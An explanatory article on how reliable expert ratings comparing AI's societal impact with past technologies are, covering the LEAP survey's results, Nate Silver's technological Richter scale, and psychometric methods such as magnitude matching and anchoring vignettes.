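# How reliable are expert ratings that compare AI's impact with past technologies?

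## What are experts asked when they compare AI with past technologies?

An impact rating is a judgment of the size of artificial intelligence's (AI's) effect on society, made on a scale whose levels are defined by past technologies, such as credit cards, electricity, or the Industrial Revolution. Several surveys now collect these ratings from experts, and grantmakers and researchers have used similar comparisons for about a decade to describe what kind of AI they mean.

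The best-documented case is a question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the US public. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, started the survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) prints the question in full. Panelists had to give the probability that, by the end of 2040, AI's "net impact on human society" would reach each of six levels in comparison with past technological events. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI asked the panel the question again in April and May 2026, and both times the experts gave most weight to level 8, the level of electricity.

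The levels run from 5 to 10. The table sets FRI's wording beside the examples of Nate Silver, the writer who invented the scale.

| Level | FRI's label | FRI's examples | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | VCR | Post-it notes (6.0), VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
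| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, Industrial Revolution | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | AI taking control from humans, other kinds of "technological singularity" |

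Each panelist gives six probabilities that add up to 100%. One panelist might put 10% on level 6, 25% on level 7, 35% on level 8, 20% on level 9 and 10% on level 10. The last two figures add up to a 30% probability of something at least as big as the Industrial Revolution.

Panelists have to interpret much of the wording themselves. "Net impact" could mean benefits minus harms, in which case a technology that did enormous good and enormous damage would rank low. It could also mean the total size of the effects, good and bad, which is how Silver uses the scale. FRI also told panelists to choose the scenario closest to their true beliefs, which is an awkward instruction when they have to give six probabilities.

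### Where the scale comes from

Silver, a statistician best known for his election forecasts, proposed the technological Richter scale (TRS) in his book *On the Edge*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes the defining passage at length. Silver borrowed two features from the Richter scale for earthquakes. His scale is logarithmic, so each level stands for ten times the impact of the level below it. And big events are rarer than small ones: earthquakes of magnitude 6 come about ten times as often as earthquakes of magnitude 7. (Seismologists would say that a step means ten times the measured shaking and roughly thirty times the energy, but Silver only needs the ten.)

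FRI's labels convey rarity well enough, since a technology of the decade should appear ten times as often as a technology of the century. The tenfold step in impact is less clear, because FRI's background note describes the scale only as "roughly logarithmic" and gives no factor. Taken literally, a factor of ten would give the rise of humans (level 10) 100,000 times the impact of a brand of windshield wipers (level 5), which seems far too low. FRI's whole levels also hide differences that appear in Silver's decimal ratings. On his numbers, the VCR, at about 6.85, had some seven times the impact of the Post-it note, at 6.0, but both are a 6 on FRI's scale.

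Silver's full scale starts at 1, with a half-formed thought in the shower, and reaches 4 when somebody pays for the invention. FRI dropped those four levels, which makes no difference for AI. Its changes at the top matter more. FRI's level 8 omits the internet, though Silver counts it among the canonical examples. At level 9, FRI left out fire, the printing press and nuclear weapons and added the Industrial Revolution. Murphy and colleagues use the printing press to explain level 9 in their summary, but the panelists did not see that example when they answered.

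The descriptions of level 10 differ in substance. Silver reasons from geology that humans have been the dominant species and have reshaped the Earth for about twelve thousand years, and that an event that ended or transformed this would open a new epoch. His leading example is AI "wresting control of this dominant position from humans." The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave its panelists only the rise of humans as a reference point. A panelist who knows Silver's book will therefore think of a loss of human control when weighing a 10, while one who doesn't must decide whether, for instance, an extremely rich 2040 with people still in charge would count. A rating of 10 also doesn't indicate whether the impact would be good or bad. Mowshowitz agrees with Silver that it would be either very good or very bad, and thinks bad is more likely. FRI asks about harm in a separate survey, described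 in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which includes a question about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

Silver's placements are one writer's opinions, and readers have disputed some of them. He puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s, next to credit cards. Mowshowitz thought this absurd and ran a poll that matched the blockchain against various technologies in the 6s. The blockchain lost badly, and he moved it down to a low 6 at best. Two people with different anchors in mind may well mean different things by the same number.

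### Who answers, and what FRI rewards

FRI wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew up lists in four fields. The computer scientists include highly cited researchers and people with top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists include people who publish on AI and technology, the industry list covers technical staff at AI companies, and the policy list covers researchers at think tanks. By the end of the first three surveys, 339 experts had completed at least one: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry respondents work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

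The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Most of those on the panel finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned the title on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. The tournament questions were about geopolitics, so the record is evidence of general forecasting skill but not of special knowledge of AI.

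Of roughly 4,000 people on FRI's lists in the four fields, 280 (about 7%) completed a survey. The other experts joined by other routes, such as recommendations from invitees. Some 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do most good, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave under-represented groups more weight to correct for these differences and found that their main results hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting corrects only for traits that FRI recorded, which did not include invitees' private opinions of AI.

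Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, which is about seven to nine minutes per question, including writing an explanation.

Panelists can earn more than the flat fee. Most LEAP questions are resolvable, which means that stated criteria can later settle the answer. FRI scores the forecasts on these questions and awards prizes for accuracy. For the probability of a yes-or-no event, it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), where lower is better. Suppose a panelist believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. Whatever she believes, reporting it honestly gives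 her the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

FRI offered no accuracy prizes for the impact question, telling panelists that it "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective". Instead, it offered ten prizes of $200 for the explanations that its staff voted most thoughtful and informative. Panelists therefore have a reason to write an interesting paragraph, but they earn nothing for the six probabilities above it. Murphy and colleagues warn that even careful respondents may use a survey to express their preferences, and they present payment for accuracy as the remedy.

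FRI could have asked about impact in a way that can be checked later, as it did for another matter of judgment in the same survey. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each one at that date. It will poll the panel in December 2030 and use the replies to settle the question. A similar vote in 2040 would not make impact any less subjective, but it would provide a result to check today's answers against.

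### Earlier definitions by comparison

Comparisons of AI with historical developments predate LEAP. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave the background to a plan by his organisation, a large grantmaker, to make the potential risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. He thinks it is worth asking of any cause whether anything in it could compare with the most significant developments in history. He expects the answer to be no for most causes, but thought it might be yes for AI. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is level 9 or 10 in LEAP's terms.

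Karnofsky saw that this left a lot of room for judgment, so he added a more detailed definition with three alternatives. AI would count as transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drove such a transition. It would also count if it could do, at about the cost of human workers, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or over half of all wages in 2016. Finally, it would count if a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of the transition. Of the three, the test about jobs and wages is the one an economist could check, at least roughly.

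Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky's organisation was then called, later wrote that most people who met the definition took it to mean something smaller, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the phrase sound less significant. To show the scale it meant, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The rise after the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other change on the chart, including those during the Black Death and both world wars. Open Philanthropy also noted that developments in AI might make a transition more or less inevitable decades before most of the impact arrives, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may already have been certain by 1810. LEAP's panelists rate the impact that AI has achieved by 2040, so someone who expects the course to be set in 2035 and the upheaval to come in 2060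 could honestly give a modest rating.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects four definitions of "transformative AI", all somewhat ambiguous, and quotes the head of Google calling AI more profound than fire or electricity. It proposes three grades, all of which require "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Narrowly transformative AI brings such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

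Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone grade technologies by how broad and how extreme the resulting change is, and they disagree with Silver about nuclear weapons. They put nuclear weapons in their lowest grade because the effects stayed within a few domains. Silver puts them at 9, above electricity, because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. Both placements are defensible. A scale with a single number forces a choice between breadth and danger, and that choice would matter a great deal for a technology with narrow uses and catastrophic potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology has clearly caused change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which seems to have come from a cluster of inventions together with other social factors. FRI's level 9 therefore lists a historical period, the industrial revolution, alongside a single invention,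 the wheel. AI may suit a comparison with the industrial revolution better than most inventions would, since it is a family of methods.

People who choose alignment work, which aims to make AI systems safe and controllable, consult such ratings because the likely size and timing of AI's effects influence how much money the work deserves and how soon. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%, and wrote that without this view AI risk would probably have remained a focus area but with a lower priority.

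He did not base that figure mainly on surveys, because he thought most of the experts surveyed had answered off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. He put more trust in long conversations with a few technical advisers, though he admitted that they were friends and not a representative sample.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Whether an impact rating should be trusted depends on three properties that people often confuse. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements of the same thing agree. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms each time a 75-kilogram person steps on it within a minute is still reliable. The obvious way to test the reliability of impact ratings is to ask the same people twice, though an answer that changes after nine months may reflect news about AI as well as noise.

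Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. If a history exam mostly rewarded neat handwriting, two graders could agree on every mark, but a school would learn little from the marks about who knows history. An impact rating could fail in the same way if it mostly reflected a panelist's enthusiasm for AI, or a liking for bold or cautious answers, rather than a considered view of what society will look like in 2040.

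Calibration is how closely stated probabilities or sizes match what turns out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking this requires a record of whether it rained on those days. FRI has not arranged a similar check for the impact question, in 2040 or at any other time.

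## What have they answered, and how stable are the answers?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel the impact question in the first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The ninth survey covered AI's risks, and the tenth, reported in FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered its benefits. FRI plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year, so a third round would come in 2027.

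### What the panel answered

FRI averaged the panelists' probabilities for each level. Murphy and colleagues used averages here, and medians for most other questions, because averaged probabilities still add up to 100%. Some entries in the table below come from subtraction. For instance, in 2025 the experts gave 63% to level 8 or above and 32% to level 9 or above, which leaves 31% for level 8 alone.

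| Group and year | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

FRI's headline in 2025 was that the median expert expects a "technology of the century", because the halfway point of the experts' distribution falls on level 8. The headline is right but easy to misread, because in both rounds the experts gave levels 9 and 10 together about as much probability as level 8. The average expert therefore saw roughly a one-in-three chance that AI would at least match the Industrial Revolution by 2040. The public saw about a one-in-five chance, and put more than half of its probability on level 7 or below, which includes technologies such as credit cards and social media.

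In 2026 the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching the top two levels, with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some company leaders expect a much larger impact. Murphy and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". Each level on Silver's scale is ten times the one below, so ten times level 9 is level 10, to which the average expert gave an 11% chance.

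FRI's summary of the second round doesn't divide up the experts' bottom 30%, but the average expected level allows a rough estimate. A panelist's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. For the panelist imagined earlier, it is (6 × 0.10) + (7 × 0.25) + (8 × 0.35) + (9 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.10) = 7.95. The experts who answered both rounds averaged 8.06 in 2026. Levels 8, 9 and 10 account for 6.06 of that (8 × 0.35 + 9 × 0.24 + 10 × 0.11). If the other experts had a similar average, the remaining 30% must contribute 2.0, which implies an average level of about 6.7. The experts therefore put perhaps 20 to 25 points on level 7 and only 5 to 10 on levels 5 and 6, down from 16 in 2025. This suggests that the biggest proportional change in nine months was that experts mostly stopped expecting AI's impact to be comparable to the VCR's.

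In their written explanations from the first round, panelists who gave high ratings tended to argue that AI first augments human intelligence and then surpasses it, and that AI will speed up its own development. Those who gave low ratings pointed to bottlenecks in energy, production capacity and chips, or to history. One wrote that the internet took 15 years to produce the web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. At that pace, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the big changes would come in 2047 or later, after the question's deadline.

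In the second round, FRI also asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad. A somewhat or very positive effect was what 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected. More superforecasters than experts were optimistic, yet superforecasters rated AI's impact slightly lower, so enthusiasm for AI can't be the only reason for high ratings, at least at the group level. Individual enthusiasts may still rate AI higher than individual sceptics do, which group averages would not show.

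### The panelists who answered twice

About two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters who had completed at least one of the first three surveys answered in both rounds (264 of 399). The Forecasting Research Institute compared the levels they expected, and did the same for the public.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Change as a multiple of impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 1.6 |
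| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 2.5 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | 1.2 |

The last column is calculated by treating each step on Silver's scale as a tenfold increase in impact, so a rise of 0.20 levels multiplies impact by 10 to the power of 0.20, or about 1.6. The superforecasters' ratings changed most, going from 0.36 levels below the experts' to 0.17 below. The public's ratings barely changed, and their distance from the experts' grew from 0.68 levels to 0.81.

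The levels that panelists thought likeliest changed more. Among the repeat experts, the share who gave level 8 their highest probability rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common first choice was level 7 in 2025 (38% of them) and level 8 in 2026 (43%). Some of this shift comes from counting only each panelist's top choice. A panelist with 33% on level 7 and 32% on level 8 counts toward level 7, but moving two points to level 8 would change her top choice. The average probability that experts gave to level 8 rose by only about four points. In 2025, 62% of the repeat experts thought a level other than the one in FRI's headline was likeliest.

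By FRI's measure of individual stability, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. If each level stands for a tenfold difference, this is a loose test, because a later rating could be anywhere from a tenth of the first to ten times it and still count as within one level.

The other 26% are therefore more interesting. Assuming that FRI compared expected levels here too, each of these panelists changed her forecast by more than she would have by moving all her probabilities up or down one level. If individual changes roughly followed a bell curve, the 15% and 11% in the tails would imply a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.9 levels, more than four times the experts' average rise.

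Two panelists picked at random might also be within one level of each other about as often as the 74% FRI found for people agreeing with themselves. Most panelists' expected levels probably lie between 7 and 9, so many pairs will be that close. If the levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, about 76% of random pairs would be within one level. With a standard deviation of 1, about 52% would be, and 74% would then indicate some real stability. FRI's summary doesn't give the agreement rate for random pairs, so it's hard to say whether 74% is good.

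Some of the movement may also be a response to news, since AI advanced while the second round was open. When that round opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about an hour and a half, with 80% success, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI on such tasks. On 8 May 2026, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A panelist who went from 7.2 to 8.5, for example, may have learned something from results like these, read "net impact" differently the second time, or simply answered in another mood. Her two ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

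Averaging over the group cancels random slips in opposite directions. With individual changes of around 0.9 levels, chance alone would typically move the average of 264 people by only about 0.05. The experts' average rose by 0.20, which is too much for chance, so opinion on the panel did shift. But averaging doesn't cancel an influence that reaches everybody at once, and a burst of publicity could raise the average just as a real advance could. FRI could learn more by asking some panelists again after two or three weeks, when the news would be mostly the same.

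The experts who stayed may also differ from those who left. Expert completions fell by 23% between the first survey and the second, and those still responding by the eighth may well hold steadier views or follow AI more closely.

### Why one technology is too few

Researchers normally report reliability as a number between 0 and 1. A common one for ratings is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the things being rated. The rest comes from the raters. An invented example shows the calculation. Three people rate four technologies on FRI's scale:

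| | Microwave oven | Smartphone | AI | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Rater B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rater C | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Variance measures spread. It is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the count. In every column, one rating is a point below the average, one equals it and one is a point above, so the variance between raters is (1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 1. The four column averages have a variance of 1.67. Disagreement between raters accounts for an estimated 1 / 3 = 0.33 of that, because each average comes from only three ratings. The remaining 1.33 estimates how much the technologies really differ. The reliability of a single rating is then 1.33 / (1.33 + 1) = 0.57, meaning that a little over half of the variation comes from the technologies and the rest from the raters.

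If only the AI ratings of 7, 8 and 9 are kept, the raters still disagree with a variance of 1, but the coefficient can't be calculated. It also requires the variance between the technologies' average ratings, and only one average is left. The same three ratings could come from a decent scale or a useless one. If the raters had also scattered their answers for microwaves, smartphones and writing around 8, the coefficient would be close to zero, because their ratings would not distinguish microwaves from writing.

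FRI has ratings only for AI. With hundreds of experts, it can estimate the panel's average rating quite precisely, but adding experts doesn't show how the panel would rate other technologies. Asking the panel to rate several of them alongside AI would provide that comparison.

FRI could calculate a different coefficient by treating the panelists as the objects of measurement and correlating their 2025 answers with their 2026 answers. A high correlation would mean that the survey reliably distinguishes people who expect a lot from AI from those who expect little. That would be useful to know, but it would be very weak evidence that the ratings reflect AI's impact, because panelists with arbitrary opinions would also produce a correlation close to 1 if they rarely changed their minds.

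Most of the earlier surveys that Murphy and colleagues review ask a different kind of question, so they don't give a parallel measurement. A well-known series led by the researcher Katja Grace asks when AI will reach particular milestones, and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks for opinions about AI's effects over the next 20 years.

### Agreement between groups and disagreement between people

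Murphy and colleagues found little sign that economists are more sceptical than people who build AI systems. From the first three surveys, they took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more or less AI progress, and compared the four expert groups in all six possible pairs, making 408 comparisons. In 32 of them, or 7.8%, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that so large a gap would arise less than one time in 20 if the groups held the same views.

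Murphy and colleagues call this similar to what chance would produce. That is a little generous, since chance would produce about 20, but the excess is hard to interpret because many of the comparisons overlap (several come from the same people answering the same question for different years). The groups are also small, between 68 and 119 people, so the tests can miss moderate differences. Only one of the 68 forecasts, the probability of level 8 or above, comes from the impact question. The result is therefore mostly about experts' forecasts in general, and only six of the comparisons concern the impact ratings.

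Superforecasters were somewhat more cautious than experts. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the 68 forecasts, lower on 26% and higher on 4%. The public differed more, expecting less progress than the experts on 71%. Careless answers could explain this gap, since the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on a survey, against 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. But when Murphy and colleagues split 832 members of the public into a more and a less accurate half, based on 24 earlier forecasting questions, neither half consistently expected more progress than the other. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

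On one broad question, the public seemed to think rapid AI progress by 2030 was more likely than the experts did. It gave FRI's rapid-progress scenario 26% and the experts gave it 23%, but that gap is too small to rely on. The question also asked what percentage of panelists would choose the scenario in 2030, while Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress. In the forum post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, a critic argues that these are different quantities, and that even an ideal forecaster would give different numbers for them. The impact question avoids this problem because it asks for probabilities directly.

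Similar group averages can hide a lot of disagreement inside each group. FRI measured this disagreement using questions on which panelists gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, and fitted a curve to each person's three numbers. The total spread of opinion is the average spread of the individual curves, which measures experts' own uncertainty, plus the spread between the centres of the curves, which measures disagreement. For example, if one expert is sure that a figure will be 10% and another is sure that it will be 30%, all of the spread is disagreement, whereas if both think that anything from 10% to 30% is equally likely, all of it is uncertainty.

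Across those questions, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variation in their answers, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. For the public, the split was 63% to 37%.

The 51% doesn't include the impact question, which didn't use low, middle and high estimates. The figure may not apply to that question, because uncertainty's share of the variation differs by subject. Uncertainty made up 41% of the variation in the experts' answers about the share of drug sales that would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027, and 65% for the share of work hours that AI would assist in 2025. FRI could calculate uncertainty's share for the impact question directly, since each panelist's six probabilities show both a centre and a spread.

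## Do two experts who give the same rating mean the same thing?

Some of the disagreement on FRI's panel may come from experts interpreting the scale differently. Two experts with the same expectations for 2040 could give different ratings because one takes "technology of the century" to mean something bigger than the other does. Experts who expect very different futures could also both choose level 8. Asking them again a year later wouldn't reveal this, since someone who reads the scale in an unusual way will probably read it the same way again.

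Researchers who study taste and pain have the same problem, and they have managed to measure how large it can be.

### What "very strong" means

*Measuring Magnitude*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on a lecture by the psychologist Linda Bartoshuk, gives the example of a woman who calls the pain of childbirth "very strong" and later says the same of a cup of tea. Listeners understand her because they know she is comparing the tea with other teas. But a researcher who compares her answer with someone else's has a problem, because each person judges by their own experience.

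Bartoshuk studies supertasters, people whose tongues have unusually many of the small structures that hold taste buds. In one experiment, she asked supertasters and ordinary tasters to rate the sweetness of a cola on a scale from zero to the maximum. Everyone chose a point slightly above the middle. She then asked them to adjust a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet. Ordinary tasters set the tone to 80 decibels and supertasters to 90. A tone 10 decibels higher sounds about twice as loud, so the cola was about twice as sweet to the supertasters, even though both groups had given it about the same sweetness rating.

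Psychologists call this technique magnitude matching. It relies on hearing and taste being unrelated. People's hearing varies, but if supertasters hear tones about as loudly on average as other people do, any difference in how the two groups match tastes to tones must come from taste. A suitable standard is hard to find. Bartoshuk (2000), in *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals*, recounts that her laboratory first used the saltiness of salt water as the standard for comparing people's sense of bitterness. Salt turned out to taste stronger to supertasters too, so those early comparisons had understated the differences.

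Words such as "strong" are "elastic", according to *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation* (Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk, 2006). They keep their order and relative spacing, but the whole set stretches to fit a person's experience. Suppose a "very strong" taste is 1.5 times as intense for supertasters as for other people, but a researcher assumes it is equally intense for both. In the researcher's comparison, a drink that tastes twice as strong to supertasters will appear only 1.33 times as strong (2 / 1.5). One that tastes 1.5 times as strong to them will appear equally strong for both groups, and one that tastes 1.2 times as strong will appear weaker for supertasters.

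Another fix changes the scale itself. Barry Green and his students spaced the adjectives along a line according to how intense people find them, so that a rating of 50 means twice the intensity of a rating of 25. Bartoshuk's group then made the top of the line the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, so that people judge a taste against pain, noise and other sensations. *Sweet Taste Adaptation to Sugars, Sucralose, and Their Blends* describes an experiment that used this scale, with "weak" at 5.8 out of 100, "moderate" at 16, "strong" at 35 and "very strong" at 53, so a strong sensation is about six times as intense as a weak one.

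The new scale made a large difference. When Bartoshuk had 97 people taste a bitter paper, over half rated it above "very strong", the highest rating an older nine-point scale allowed. In another test, people who found the bitter chemical more intense also found sugar sweeter. The correlation (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one) was 0.32 on Green's scale but 0.09 on a nine-point scale, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

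Personal habits still affect ratings on the improved scale. In *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function*, people used it to rate the heaviness of six jars of sand. Those who gave higher ratings for bitterness also tended to give higher ratings for weight (a correlation of 0.46). A sensitive tongue shouldn't make a jar feel heavier, so some people must simply prefer higher numbers. The experimenters used the jar ratings to correct for this.

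### Anchoring vignettes

People can mean different things by the same survey answer, and this can seriously mislead researchers. The economist Amartya Sen noticed that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the longest life expectancy, report the most illness in India, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala. Judging by these answers alone, Americans would seem the least healthy of the three.

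King, Murray and colleagues (2004) quote Sen's example and propose a correction in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five possible answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then asked the same question about five invented people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison's neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and "suffers in silence".

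Short descriptions like these are called anchoring vignettes. Moses has the same amount of say whoever reads about him, so if one respondent gives him "some say" and another gives him "no say at all", they differ in how they use the answers, apart from random slips. Researchers then compare each person's rating of herself with her ratings of the invented people. One respondent might give herself "some say" and Jane "a lot of say", while another gives herself "little say" and Jane "no say at all". The second respondent chose the lower answer for herself, but she ranks above Jane and the first ranks below Jane, so by the common standard the second has more say.

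The correction reversed the ranking of the two countries. In the raw answers from 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election that observers widely declared free and fair, and nothing like that had happened in China. After the correction, the Mexicans had more say. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. Eyesight, unlike political say, can be tested objectively. In a similar comparison, people rated their own eyesight higher in China than in Slovakia, but the Slovaks did much better on an eye chart, and the corrected ratings agreed with the chart.

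The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that each person uses the answers in the same way for herself as for the invented people. A respondent who holds herself to a stricter standard than Alison violates it. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each description in the same way. It fails if one respondent takes a vignette to be about personal connections while the others take it to be about elections.

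King and colleagues also tried shortcuts, such as asking people to choose the vignette closest to their own situation. These worked less well, partly because people found it hard to keep all the descriptions in mind at once. FRI's question is similar to choosing the closest vignette, because panelists match AI to the nearest of several historical examples but never rate the examples themselves.

### How much habits differ

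Readers may fill gaps in a vignette with details from their own lives, or feel more sympathy than other readers do for the person in it. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, therefore added questions about things that look the same to everybody, such as how dark a circle is. They put these and other questions to 3,358 online workers, who answered on a slider from 0 to 100. If one person rates a circle at 60 and another at 75, the circle can't explain the difference.

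Two numbers described people's habits in using the scale quite well. The "shifter" moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the "stretcher" determines how much of the scale they use. If the average person rates two circles 50 and 80, someone with a stretcher of 0.5 and a shifter of 30 would rate them 55 and 70 (0.5 × 50 + 30 and 0.5 × 80 + 30). Roughly three-fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was general, meaning that a person had the same habits whatever the question was about. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variation in shifters and nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted.

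People's reported well-being varied less than half as much once Benjamin and colleagues had removed the effects of these habits and random error. If something similar were true of impact ratings, much of the apparent disagreement about AI would come from experts using the scale differently. The effect may well be smaller for LEAP, because FRI's scale has a named example at every level, whereas the well-being slider was labelled only at its ends, with "lowest level possible" and "highest level possible". Still, if experts do have lasting habits in how they use the scale, those habits would help to explain why 74% of FRI's participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

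*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers on well-being, without assuming that people treat the steps of a scale as exactly equal. The direction of an effect nearly always held up, but comparisons of the sizes of effects were unreliable. By analogy, FRI's finding that superforecasters raised their ratings between 2025 and 2026 is more trustworthy than the 2.5-fold increase in impact calculated from those ratings. Comparisons between experts and the public are riskier, because if the two groups read the labels differently, even the direction could be wrong, as it was for China and Mexico.

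### Which electricity?

Level 8 is defined by electricity, but experts who choose it could be thinking of electricity at different stages of its spread. LEAP's deadline, the end of 2040, comes 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, and 18 years later hardly any American homes had electricity. By 1920 about a third did. Today almost every home in rich countries has it, as do about nine in ten people worldwide.

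Two panelists could agree that AI's impact by 2040 will be about as large as electricity's was by 1920, and that electricity's impact is ten times larger today than it was then, yet give different ratings. The panelist who takes level 8 to mean electricity in 1920 would answer 8, and the one who takes it to mean electricity today would answer 7. If both had answered 8, their forecasts would have differed by a factor of ten. A similar problem arises when panelists have different regions in mind. An AI that transforms office work in rich countries but barely affects farming villages elsewhere could match electricity's impact in the United States but not worldwide.

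The ambiguity of "net impact" can make a difference of similar size. Suppose a panelist expects benefits worth 100 units and harms worth 60. The impact is 40 if she subtracts the harms and 160 if she adds them. The second figure is four times the first, a difference of 0.6 levels on Silver's scale, which is three times the rise in the experts' average between 2025 and 2026.

### Is a new electricity normal?

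A dispute about whether AI is a "normal technology" shows how differently people can interpret comparisons with past technologies. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay with that phrase in its title in April 2025. They placed AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) puts it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their warning that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact".

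Narayanan and Kapoor mean mainly that AI's impact will be slow. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and harms appear when people put AI to use, which requires new products, new habits and often new laws. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They therefore want policy to focus on deployment and on resilience, meaning institutions' ability to react quickly to unforeseen effects. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and sums up the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose drastic measures motivated by fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence, because they think these would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal.

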